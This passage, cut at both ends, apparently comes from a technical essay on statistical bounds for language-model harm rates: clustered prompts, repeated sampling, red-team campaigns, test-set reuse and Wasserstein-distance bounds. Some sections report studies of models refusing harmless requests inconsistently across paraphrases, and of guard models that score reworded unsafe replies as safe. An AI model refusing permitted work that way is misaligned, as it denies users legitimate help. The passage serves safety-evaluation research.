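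A beta-binomial model describes the dependence directly. It gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread that rho determines. Harmless replies from a family are then evidence that its rate is low. After i of them, the chance that the next reply is harmful falls from p to

p(1 − rho)/(1 − rho + i rho)

At a correlation of 0.1, the tenth prompt in an otherwise clean family has half the chance of the first to reveal harm. Multiplying the chances of a harmless reply over all the prompts gives the probability of a clean result, and the upper limit is the p at which that probability equals delta. These are the limits after 3,000 clean prompts, at 95% confidence and a correlation of 0.1:

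| Family size | Effective sample size | Limit from the shortcut | Beta-binomial limit | Limit from one prompt per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| 25 | 882 | 0.34% | 0.20% | 2.5% |

Here the shortcut is too cautious because much of the extra variance comes from families with several harmful responses, while a clean result depends only on whether any family has at least one. The last column uses only one prompt from each family, so it holds whatever the correlation is.

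A clean result gives no estimate of rho, because every outcome is the same. The developer has to take rho from an earlier test or assume a pessimistic value. For families of 10, the limit can be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.99%, depending on the value used.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the observed covariance within each family to the usual variance. They don't require a beta distribution, but like the usual standard error they are zero after a clean result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) obtains the same covariance from a model that gives each family its own offset, provided that all pairs within a family are equally correlated. A disagreement between the two methods suggests that some families are more repetitive than others. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered tests and found that only a Bayesian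 beta-binomial interval contained the true rate as often as it should. They generated the data from the same model that the interval assumes, which favoured it.

### New prompts or more replies

Several replies to the same prompt also form a family. With n prompts and K replies to each, Miller's decomposition, written in terms of the harm function h(x), gives the variance of the score as

Var(h(x))/n + E[h(x)(1 − h(x))]/(nK)

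The between-prompt term, on the left, comes from differences among prompts, and the within-prompt term comes from the randomness of replies. Raising K shrinks only the within-prompt term. In Miller's example, h(x) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Using two replies per prompt instead of one then cuts the variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

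For rarer harm, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a 10% chance of a harmful reply and the others have none, so the harm rate is 0.1%. If the developer can collect 3,000 replies, 3,000 prompts with one reply each give a standard error of 0.058 percentage points, while 300 prompts with ten replies each give 0.079. Even unlimited replies to the 300 prompts would only match the precision of one reply to each of 3,000. About 5% of the time, the 300 would include none of the vulnerable prompts, and resampling would then never reveal harm. If the same harm rate came from 1 prompt in 1,000 that always produces a harmful reply, a sample of 300 would include no such prompts 74% of the time.

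Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, does not solve this. Miller advises against it because it changes the model under study. A model that answers a dangerous question in 10% of its replies might refuse every time at temperature zero. Repeated grading has a similar problem, since a model that judges the same item many times tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to these repeated judgements.

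#### Two rates for Claude 2

Published results don't always make clear whether they count prompts or replies. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Counted by prompt, that is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful.

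The rate per reply matters more for deployment because replies are what users receive. If Anthropic counted a prompt as harmful when at least one of its five replies was harmful, then between 4 and 20 replies were harmful, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card reports that in one of the four cases about half of the sampled replies showed the failure, which suggests that the total was somewhere in between.

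Under that counting rule, the rate per prompt would also rise with the number of replies sampled per prompt. If each reply to a prompt has a 10% chance of being harmful, 41% of batches of five replies will contain at least one harmful reply, as will almost every batch of 100. Two developers who sampled different numbers of replies could therefore report different rates per prompt for the same model.

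#### Sampling each prompt many times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sampled each prompt up to 100 times. With three replies per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 replies per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of replies and Gemma 3N E4B in 19.5%. These failures include incoherent replies and replies that don't clearly refuse. The rates for harmful content alone were 1.3% and 5.4%.

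Deeper sampling can't be the whole explanation. More replies to the same prompts make an average more precise but don't change its expected value, and both tests ran at temperature zero. Converted to the shallow test's scale, Gemma's deep-test results would average about 0.88, which is too far below 0.978 to be chance. Something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the two tests.

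Broadwater's estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 replies per prompt. By then the within-prompt term is small, but the between-prompt term is still estimated from 90 prompts. The projection for Gemma, about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, therefore applies to queries spread evenly over those 90 prompts. Broadwater also cautions that shared server conditions may make replies correlated, in which case the uncertainty estimates would be too low.

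#### Calculating the chance of harm for each prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) replaces most of this sampling with a calculation. Its program builds a tree of the model's possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. It separately adds up the probabilities of finished replies that satisfy a rule and of those that break it. The remaining probability is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on h(x). Unlike the method of Nazeri and colleagues, which bounds harm only from below, BEAVER can also show that a prompt is safe.

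Knowing h(x) removes the within-prompt term, but the developer still needs a sample of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks and called a prompt risky if they could show that the model's reply had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. They then applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of risky prompts. On a task about leaking private email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

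That is a lower limit, because they counted unresolved prompts as not risky. A developer who wants an upper limit has to count them as risky. On the toxicity task, Qwen3-30B-A3B had 93 risky prompts, 74 safe ones and 133 unresolved, so the share of risky prompts in that sample could be anywhere from 31% to 75%. A prompt in the safe group may still break the rule in up to 10% of replies. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need a far lower threshold or a bound on the average of h(x).

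The 300 prompts for each task combined adversarial instructions with only 32 to 50 base requests. The prompts were drawn independently from that fixed collection, so the interval is valid for the collection. But for requests in general, the number of independent units is closer to 50 than to 300. BEAVER also needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, and the tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens.

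### A campaign is one trial

Human attackers usually read each refusal before writing the next prompt. Kaur counts 100 probes sent this way by one expert as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. If the expert's basic idea doesn't work on the model, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

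Twenty failed campaigns of 100 probes each contain 2,000 harmless replies. Treating the probes as independent prompts would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the chance of a harmful reply. Counting each campaign as one trial gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. A skilled campaign can provide much more evidence than one prompt, so twenty may still be worth running. If the experts running the campaigns share notes, the campaigns are not independent either, and even 13.9% is too low.

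### Reusing a test set

All of these bounds assume that the test prompts had no influence on the model. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts, including 30 of the 3,000 in a test. The developer trains it to refuse those 30, and the training affects nothing else. The model now passes the same test, and the formula gives a limit of 0.1%, although the rate on new prompts is still about 1%. Real safety training usually also affects responses to prompts it didn't use, but running the old prompts again can't measure how much.

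The simplest remedy is a final test on held-out prompts that nobody has used to tune the model. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such sets under controlled access, and that developers register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. The developer should hold out whole families of prompts, since testing new paraphrases of a template used in training reveals little about how the model handles other templates. Once the developer has acted on the failures in a held-out set, that set has become training material and the next test needs a new one.

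Fresh prompts are not enough if the developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. If each of twenty unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Computing each limit with delta/20 restores the guarantee here too, and a limit of 0.1% then takes 5,989 clean prompts per test instead of 2,995. A developer who doesn't know how many tests there will be can assign half of delta to the first and halve the amount for each later test. That takes about 3,690 clean prompts for the first test and 9,920 for the tenth.

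The developer can reuse the same hidden prompts for all twenty looks, but only if it learns nothing from each look except whether the model passed. Until a version passes, the developer knows only how many have failed, so its choice of the next version can't depend on which prompts are in the set. Twenty limits calculated with delta/20 then remain valid together. If the developer also sees the failing prompts, it can fit each new version to them, and dividing delta by twenty no longer guarantees that the bound is valid. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the prompts and reporting only a pass or a fail, though the developer would then have to use other prompts to find the cause of each failure.

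## What does the Wasserstein distance add to a simple count?

Even hidden prompts that nobody has used for training give a bound only for Q, the distribution they came from. To extend the bound to P, the distribution of prompts in public use, the developer needs to measure how much the two distributions differ. One candidate measure is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, or W1, which depends on how far apart the prompts themselves are. Evaluators usually measure the distance between two prompts by comparing their embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent the prompts. A good embedding gives prompts with similar meanings nearby vectors.

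### Moving probability

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares the two distributions to piles of dirt. The work of reshaping one pile into the other is the amount of dirt times the distance it travels, and W1 is the least work needed. Since each distribution has a total probability of 1, W1 is also the average distance the dirt travels when moved with the least work.

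A plan for moving the probability pairs a random deployment prompt X with a random test prompt Y, so that X on its own still follows P and Y on its own still follows Q. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. If d(X, Y) is the distance between the two prompts, then

W1(P, Q) = the smallest average of d(X, Y) that any coupling can achieve

Suppose each embedding were a single number, so that prompts lay on a line. A test set has four prompts, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with weight 1/4. In deployment, half of all prompts are at 1, a quarter are at 2 and a quarter are at 5. The plan with the smallest total of weight times distance moves the weight at 0 to 1, moves the weight at 3 to 5, and leaves the rest where it is. Its total is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2, so W1 is 0.75. Moving the weight at 0 to 5 and the weight at 3 to 1 would give a total of 1.75. On a line, pairing the points in order from left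 to right always gives the smallest total.

### From a distance to a bound on harm

To turn this distance into a statement about harm, the developer has to assume that similar prompts lead to similar harm. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the harm function can change per unit of distance, so |h(x) − h(y)| is never more than L × d(x, y). For any coupling of P with the empirical distribution Q_n,

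E_P[h] − E_Qn[h] = E[h(X) − h(Y)] ≤ L × E[d(X, Y)]

The cheapest coupling makes the right-hand side L × W1, which gives

E_P[h] ≤ E_Qn[h] + L × W1(P, Q_n)

If h(x) = 0.1x in the example on the line, then L = 0.1. The average harm is 0.15 on the test prompts and 0.225 in deployment. The difference of 0.075 equals L × W1 because all the probability that moves goes towards greater harm. For most harm functions, some of the movement's effects on harm would cancel out, and the bound would be loose.

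Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that W1(P, Q) equals the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all functions f whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. W1 is therefore the smallest number that bounds this difference for every such harm function. Kuhn and colleagues derive the bound from this duality theorem.

The developer doesn't observe E_Qn[h], the average probability of harm over the test prompts, because each prompt usually gets only one reply. The exact limit for a clean result also applies to this average, so 3,000 harmless replies limit it to 0.10% at 95% confidence. The limit on deployment harm is then 0.10% plus the distance term, L × W1(P, Q_n).

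### Sampling and shift

W1 obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from P to Q_n directly is never longer than going through Q:

W1(P, Q_n) ≤ W1(P, Q) + W1(Q, Q_n)

Adding prompts shrinks only the sampling distance, W1(Q, Q_n). If L is 0.02 and W1(P, Q) is 0.25, the shift adds 0.5 percentage points to the limit, however many prompts the developer tests.

For a single harm function, the developer can avoid the sampling distance by using the count to get from the test result to Q, and W1 only to get from Q to P:

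E_P[h] ≤ (exact upper limit on E_Q[h]) + L × W1(P, Q)

With 3,000 clean prompts and the same L and shift, this limit is 0.60%. It is usually the better choice because the exact limit falls in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling distance falls more slowly. But it requires knowing W1(P, Q). This distance can be estimated from samples of prompts without graded replies, but the estimate has its own sampling error.

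### What the distance provides

Unlike a count alone, the Wasserstein bound can limit harm under a P that differs from Q, if L and the distance from P to Q are small enough.

The Wasserstein distance also covers many harms at once. W1(P, Q_n) depends only on the prompts, so if it is small, the bound holds for harassment, privacy leaks and any other harm with the same L. It also holds for every version of the model with that L, including the one the developer picks because it scored best. Kuhn and colleagues describe how such a choice usually leads to the optimizer's curse, in which the best test score is on average better than the true performance. The advantage over a simple count is modest for a short list of versions, because a count can cover twenty versions by dividing delta by twenty, which only doubles the number of clean prompts. The advantage is larger when nobody can list the versions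 in advance.

This generality depends entirely on L. If training teaches a model to refuse only the 30 test prompts it failed, as in the earlier example, its harm function drops sharply at those points, which makes L enormous and the bound almost useless.

Many other measures of difference fail when one of the distributions is a finite sample. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q_n is the average, over prompts drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q_n give to each prompt. Q_n gives zero probability to every prompt outside the test set, so the divergence is infinite if users can send a prompt that the developer didn't test. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that W1 generally stays finite in such cases. An untested prompt adds little to W1 if a tested prompt is nearby.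 Kuhn and colleagues add that every distribution within a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q_n consists only of tested prompts, so a worst case over those distributions leaves out any harm from untested prompts.

### Does harm change gradually with wording?

Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so distances run from 0 to 2. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which are often close paraphrases, are about 0.45 apart. If a model always gives a harmful reply to one and always refuses the other, this pair alone makes L at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2, because L is the steepest change between any two prompts. The distance term then stays below 1% only if W1 is below about 0.0045.

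Recent experiments suggest that such pairs are common in some models, though most of the evidence concerns refusals of harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts from 2,000 requests and their paraphrases. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted and scored how differently the model had processed them compared with the refused one. By their threshold, about half of the refusals from two Llama 2 models severely contradicted accepted neighbours, but almost none of Qwen 3's did. Mistral 7B refused about as often as Qwen 3 but much less consistently. The scores varied widely even among prompts with similarities between 0.9 and 1.0, so closeness in the embedding didn't reliably predict how the model would process a prompt. These scores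 can't be converted into a value of L, because they combine several internal signals and don't measure harm.

Anonto and colleagues suggest that refusals are more consistent near genuinely risky wording, which would help anyone trying to bound harm, but their results fit overlap in wording better than risk. About 28% of refusals were severely inconsistent among risky-looking paraphrases, compared with around 60% among safe, close ones. However, the rate was also about 27% among low-risk paraphrases that shared little wording with the original. The evidence is thin, since these groups contained between 11 and 32 refusals each.

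In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models received 200 requests that began with a claim of legal authority. Rewording the claim without changing its length or style changed Llama's refusals by only one. The same kind of rewording raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57 when the claim was a lawyer's and from 29 to 55 when it was a supreme court's. Wording alone therefore turned at least 23 of the 200 requests from answers into refusals for Apertus, so an L measured on one model can't be assumed for another.

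*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. In small open-weight models, replacing the word most likely to trigger a refusal made the models refuse harmful prompts less often, but the average harmfulness of their replies, as scored by an automated grader, rose by at most 0.04. The typical effect of changing a single word therefore seems small, but L depends on the largest effect.

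The largest effect can be much greater than the typical one. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports measuring a Lipschitz ratio directly, though for a different quantity. Its experiment made small random changes to the embeddings of 100 mathematics, coding and science prompts, and compared the shift in the model's next-token probabilities with the change in the log-likelihood of the rest of the reply. The fitted slope was about 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5, nearly 40 times as high. A guarantee would need the largest ratio, which must be at least as high as the 95th percentile.

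#### Can anyone establish L?

Averaging over sampled replies makes the harm function smoother, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains for changes to a model's weights. The unsafe rate then changes smoothly as long as the token probabilities do, although L may still be large. If the model instead always picks the most probable token, a tiny change can switch the whole reply. The same reasoning applies to small changes in the vectors that the model reads. But the embeddings used to calculate W1 often come from a separate model, which may give nearly the same vector to two prompts that differ only in the word that makes one of them harmful.

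No sample of prompts can prove that L holds for every prompt. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore requires an L calculated from the network's parameters before it gives a bound under shift. This calculation is difficult for large language models, and Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that some mappings inside these models may not have a finite L everywhere. A proof would also have to cover the grader, because the measured harm depends on both the model and the grader.

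Graders can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models, which score replies for safety. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a clearly safe score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Depending on the model, 36% to 75% of the replies it confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies changed label when paraphrased. Some of the unsafe groups were probably small, but the direction of the changes is worrying because a harmful reply can pass as harmless when reworded.

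A developer could allow for exceptions instead of requiring L to hold for every pair. If the chosen coupling produces a pair that breaks the L limit with probability at most q, and severity is at most 1, the bound becomes

E_P[h] ≤ E_Qn[h] + L × W1(P, Q_n) + q

This is a more realistic assumption, but for a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, q has to be below 1 in 100,000. Experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand paraphrases can't show that q is that small.

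### A bound for harmful-or-harmless outcomes

When each prompt either leads to harm or doesn't, the harm function jumps from 0 to 1, so a Lipschitz constant is of little use. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that doesn't need one. Let A be the set of prompts that lead to harm, and let A_R be the wider set of all prompts within distance R of some prompt in A.

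Take the cheapest coupling of P with Q_n. Whenever the deployment prompt X is in A, its partner Y is either within R of X, which puts Y in A_R, or more than R away. The average distance between partners is W1, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction W1/R of the pairs can be more than R apart. Therefore

P(A) ≤ Q_n(A_R) + W1(P, Q_n)/R

The developer can choose R. A larger R reduces the distance term but puts more test prompts inside the widened region. In effect, 1/R replaces L. The developer no longer has to assume that harm changes gradually, but now has to know how many test prompts lie near a harmful one.

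Campi and colleagues illustrate their version of the bound by drawing 500 random points in a disk of radius 1 and constructing their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A new point outside the hull counts as a failure. The new points could come from any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 from the original. After trying 30 values of R, with an allowance for picking the best, they obtained an upper limit of 20.9% on the failure rate, with 99.9% confidence. At the best value, R = 0.023, the distance term accounts for about 4.3 percentage points of that limit.

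They then calculated the failure rate for two unfavourable shifts. Moving the probability near the edge of the disk out to the edge gave a failure rate of 7.2%. Moving probability from just inside the hull to just outside it gave 11.8%, so the limit was less than twice the rate in a bad case. With 2,000 points and a distance of 0.0001, the limit was 6.6% and the two rates were 2.6% and 3.7%.

The bound does well here, but the example also shows that a small shift can cause many more misses. Without a shift, a hull around 500 points misses about 5% of new points on average. Moving probability by an average of one thousandth of the disk's radius more than doubled that rate, because all the movement was at the boundary.

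For the disk, Campi and colleagues can calculate which points lie within R of a failure because they know the exact shape of the hull. For a language model, a harmless reply to a test prompt doesn't show that the prompt is outside A_R. The developer would have to show that no text within R of it leads to harm, and an unsuccessful search for such a text wouldn't prove that none exists. Methods such as randomized smoothing can certify a classifier's output for all inputs near a given one, but Zhou and colleagues note that these methods need many runs per prompt and apply mainly to classification.

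### The worst case within a given distance

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation uses the same ideas to choose among models or decisions. The developer considers every distribution within a distance epsilon of Q_n, a set called a Wasserstein ball, and calculates the highest expected harm under any of them. The developer then picks the model for which this worst case is lowest.

Kuhn and colleagues explain that if epsilon is large enough for the ball to contain P with probability at least 1 − delta, the worst-case harm is an upper confidence bound on the harm in deployment. This bound holds for the actual number of test prompts, not only in the infinite limit, and for the chosen model even though the developer used the same data to choose it. Epsilon must cover both the sampling distance and the shift, because a radius that covers only the sampling distance gives a guarantee for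 Q rather than P.

The worst case is never more than the test average plus epsilon × L, so the duality bound is a simple version of it. A more exact formula sets a price c on each unit of distance:

worst-case harm = the minimum over c ≥ 0 of [c × epsilon + the average over test prompts x of max over z of (h(z) − c × d(z, x))]

For each test prompt x, the formula finds the prompt z with the most harm after subtracting a penalty for its distance from x. If harm is all or nothing, setting c = 1/R and counting every test prompt in A_R as fully harmful gives the widened-region bound again.

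Suppose 3,000 test prompts are all harmless, 30 of them are 0.1 away from the nearest harmful prompt, and the other 2,970 are 0.5 away. Let epsilon be 0.01. The harm rate rises most if the 30 closest prompts, which hold 1% of the probability, are moved first, and this uses 0.001 of epsilon. The remaining 0.009 is enough to move another 1.8% a distance of 0.5, so the worst-case harm rate is 2.8%. The widened-region bound gives 3.0% with R just below 0.5, and 10% with R just below 0.1.

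*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to image classifiers and defines adversarial accuracy as the lowest share of correct labels under any distribution in the ball. This is a stricter test than altering every image by up to a fixed amount, because an attacker can make small changes to images near the boundary between two labels and larger changes to harder ones. Bai and colleagues can't calculate the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so they approximate it for small distances, assuming that the loss has a finite L. Such approximations are useful for comparing models, but they don't provide the guarantee in the theory, even for images.

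### The cost for rare harm

The assistant in the earlier example has a tolerance of 1 harmful conversation in 100,000. If R is 0.5, two texts with embeddings of length 1 are within R of each other when their cosine similarity is at least 0.875. Even if no test prompt lies within R of a harmful one, the developer needs W1(P, Q_n)/0.5 to be at most 0.00001, so W1 must be at most 0.000005.

If there is no shift and the sampling distance is 1/√n, reducing that distance to 0.000005 takes 1/0.000005², or 4 × 10^10, prompts. A simple count establishes the same limit at 95% confidence with 299,572 clean prompts drawn directly from P, about 130,000 times fewer. The count is clearly the better method for a single harm rate when the developer can sample from real use.

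Using the count for the sampling error avoids most of this problem, but the shift between test prompts and real prompts still has to be tiny. W1 is an average, so a large change in a few prompts can give the same distance as a trivial change in all of them. A distance of 0.000005 allows 1 prompt in 100,000 to move by 0.5. If real prompts differed from test prompts by an average of 0.001, perhaps because users write different greetings, the term W1/R would add 0.2 percentage points to the limit, which is 200 times the tolerance.

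The Lipschitz version has a similar problem. With a shift of 0.25, L would have to be at most 0.00004 to meet the tolerance. Since embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, the chance of harm could then differ by at most 0.00008 between any two prompts. If one prompt were completely safe, no prompt could have more than a 1 in 12,500 chance of a harmful reply. A developer who could prove that assumption would have little need for the test, and any jailbreak that works reliably contradicts it.

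A stronger assumption about the shift would remove the distance term. If some coupling pairs every deployment prompt with a prompt from Q no more than R away, then P(A) is at most Q(A_R). This assumption might be reasonable for a service whose users fill in a fixed form, but it is less so for a general assistant, because members of the public can type anything into it.

The bound is more useful when the tolerance is looser. With R = 0.5 and a total distance of 0.01, it adds 2 percentage points, which a developer trying to show that a failure rate is below 5% could accept. Getting the sampling distance that low may still require many prompts, because it shrinks as fast as 1/√n only when prompts vary in very few directions.

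## Why does the required number grow with the dimension of the input?

The sampling distance, W1(Q, Q_n), is small only if most prompts that Q produces lie close to a test prompt. The number of places a prompt can lie grows exponentially with the number of directions in which prompts vary, so a fixed number of test prompts leaves most of those places empty.

A simplified model shows exactly how the dimension d enters the calculation. Suppose each prompt is a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, all points are equally likely, and the distance between two prompts is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The points then fill a unit cube in d dimensions. Real embeddings don't fill their space so evenly.

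### Counting volume

The points within a distance r of a test prompt form a small cube with sides of length 2r and volume (2r)^d. The cubes around n test prompts therefore cover a volume of at most n(2r)^d. If that is no more than 1/2, at least half of the probability lies farther than r from every test prompt. Any coupling has to move that half by at least r, so W1 is at least r/2. Writing epsilon for r/2 gives

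W1(Q, Q_n) ≥ epsilon whenever n ≤ ½ × (4 × epsilon)^(−d)

For epsilon = 0.05, the right-hand side is half of 5^d, which is about 12 prompts in two dimensions, 4.9 million in ten and 4.8 × 10^13 in twenty. A distance of 0.05 is a fairly loose target, because with a Lipschitz constant of 1 it adds 5 percentage points to the limit on harm.

The argument is wasteful, because it counts every distance above r as r and every smaller distance as zero. The share of probability farther than r from all the test prompts is at least 1 − n(2r)^d for every r, and adding this up over r, until it reaches zero, gives a better bound on the average distance:

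W1(Q, Q_n) ≥ d/(2(d + 1)) × n^(−1/d)

In ten dimensions, this shows that even 3.9 billion prompts are too few to reach a W1 distance of 0.05, up from 4.9 million. It also shows that a typical test achieves little. A single prompt at the centre of the ten-dimensional cube has a W1 distance of 0.45 from the uniform distribution, and with 3,000 prompts the distance is still at least 0.20. Halving the bound in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many prompts, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

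A carefully spaced set of prompts faces the same limit as a random one, because the argument doesn't depend on how the developer chose them. Kuhn and colleagues cite a general version of this result, in which the best possible set of n points can't approach a distribution faster than n^(−1/d) in the worst case, and random draws achieve that rate. Weed and Bach call it rather surprising that random points do so well. A developer who selects prompts for diversity can reduce the distance by a constant factor but can't change the exponent.

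### How fast the distance falls

The volume argument shows that some number of prompts is too few. To find a number that is enough, Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, move the probability in stages. Cut the cube into 2^d cells with sides of 1/2, cut each of those into 2^d cells with sides of 1/4, and continue. Stage l has 2^(dl) cells. If a cell has probability q, the share of test prompts that land in it typically differs from q by at most √(q/n). Over all the cells of that stage, the mismatch adds up to at most √(2^(dl)/n). Correcting it means moving that much probability a distance of roughly 2^(−l), at a cost of

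2^(−l) × √(2^(dl)/n) = 2^(l(d/2 − 1))/√n

In one dimension, each stage contributes less than the one before, so the coarsest cells contribute the most and the total is proportional to 1/√n. In two dimensions, every stage contributes the same amount, and the number of stages grows with the logarithm of n. In three or more dimensions, the finer stages contribute more than the coarse ones. The cutting can stop once there are about as many cells as prompts, when the stage's contribution and the width of a cell are both about n^(−1/d).

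For inputs in a bounded region, Fournier and Guillin's rates for the average of W1(Q, Q_n) are therefore

- at most C/√n when d = 1
- at most C log(1 + n)/√n when d = 2
- at most C/n^(1/d) when d is 3 or more

C depends only on d and the size of the region. Unbounded inputs add a term that depends on the moments of the distribution. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) considers distributions whose density stays between two positive limits, so that no region is empty or crowded. This condition does not improve the rate in three or more dimensions. It helps only in two dimensions, where the square root of the logarithm replaces the logarithm.

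A confidence bound needs more than the average. Fournier and Guillin also prove that, for bounded inputs in three or more dimensions,

probability that W1(Q, Q_n) ≥ x is at most C × exp(−c × n × x^d)

The exponent contains x² in place of x^d when d = 1, and (x/log(2 + 1/x))² when d = 2. For larger d, setting the right-hand side equal to delta gives n = ln(C/delta)/(c × x^d). Higher confidence requires few extra prompts, as it did for a simple count, because delta appears only inside a logarithm. A smaller target x requires many more because x is raised to the power d. Fournier and Guillin do not give values for C and c, so a developer can't compute a sample size from this inequality.

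### Real sample sizes

Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, reworked the earlier proofs to obtain explicit constants. For any distribution on the unit cube, with the largest-coordinate distance, the average W1 is at most 2.42/√n in one dimension, 3.72/n^(1/3) in three and 2.09/n^(1/5) in five. His formula gives constants of 1.81 in ten dimensions and 1.87 in twenty. Solving for an average distance of 0.05 gives the last column of this table:

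| Dimension | Too few prompts, by the half-volume argument | Too few prompts, by the average-distance argument | Enough prompts, by Fournier's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | about 2,340 |
| 2 | 12 | 44 | about 29,000 |
| 3 | 62 | 421 | about 412,000 |
| 5 | 1,562 | about 40,000 | about 128 million |
| 10 | 4.9 million | 3.9 billion | 3.9 × 10^15 |
| 20 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^19 | about 3 × 10^31 |

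The true requirement for evenly spread prompts lies between the last two columns. In ten dimensions, these columns differ by a factor of about a million because their constants differ by a factor of four, and the number of prompts grows with the tenth power of the constant. Fournier estimates that his constants for this distance are at most 5.6 times too large in four or more dimensions, and he hopes that even this is pessimistic.

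The assistant in the running example needs 300,000 prompts for a simple count. With that many prompts, Fournier's bound guarantees an average distance of 0.05 in two dimensions but not in three. For evenly spread prompts, the volume argument rules out an average distance that small in six or more dimensions. In three to five dimensions, these bounds don't show whether 300,000 prompts are enough.

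Embeddings usually require the ordinary straight-line distance, which is less favourable. For points in a ball of diameter 1, Fournier's bound in ten dimensions is 5.73/n^(1/10). W1 is at most 1 in such a ball, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 5.73^10, or about 38 million. In 500 dimensions, which is fewer than many embeddings have, the constant falls to 4.12, but the bound is uninformative below about 10^307 prompts.

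### The fluctuations do not depend on dimension

One part of the problem stays easy in any dimension. Suppose the largest distance between two prompts is 1, and a developer replaces one of the n test prompts with another. This moves a weight of 1/n by at most 1, so W1(Q, Q_n) changes by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions that no single observation can change by much, then gives the bound that Weed and Bach prove:

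probability that W1(Q, Q_n) exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²)

With 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence, t is 0.022 whether d is 1 or 1,000. This is the same margin as in Hoeffding's inequality, for the same reason. In ten dimensions, the sampling distance for 3,000 prompts is at least 0.20 on every draw and rarely more than 0.022 above its average, so drawing a new set to get a smaller distance would help very little.

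The small fluctuations also let the developer measure the distance instead of deriving it from d. Let Q'_n be a second, independent sample of n prompts from Q, which needs no replies or grading. If the developer could draw many such samples, their distributions would average out to Q itself. W1 is convex, which means that the distance to an average is never more than the average of the distances. The average distance from Q_n to a fresh sample is therefore at least W1(Q, Q_n), and one fresh sample is unlikely to fall far below that average. With confidence 1 − delta,

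W1(Q, Q_n) ≤ W1(Q_n, Q'_n) + √(ln(1/delta)/(2n))

A computer can calculate W1 between two sets of 3,000 embeddings, so this limit requires no assumption about dimension. For embeddings of length 1, the largest distance is 2 and the margin doubles to 0.045. If the prompts vary in many directions, the developer will find that the measured distance is large.

A lower limit is even simpler to estimate. W1(Q, Q_n) is at least the average distance from a fresh prompt to its nearest neighbour in the test set, because all of Q's probability has to move at least as far as the nearest test prompt. If fresh prompts are typically as near to a test prompt as the close paraphrases in the earlier example, which were about 0.45 apart, then W1 is at least about 0.45. One such pair with opposite outcomes makes L at least 2.2, so L × W1 can be about 1 or more, and the bound then allows any harm rate. This can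 happen even with a test set that contains a close paraphrase of nearly every prompt users might send, which would be remarkably thorough by ordinary standards.

### Intrinsic dimension

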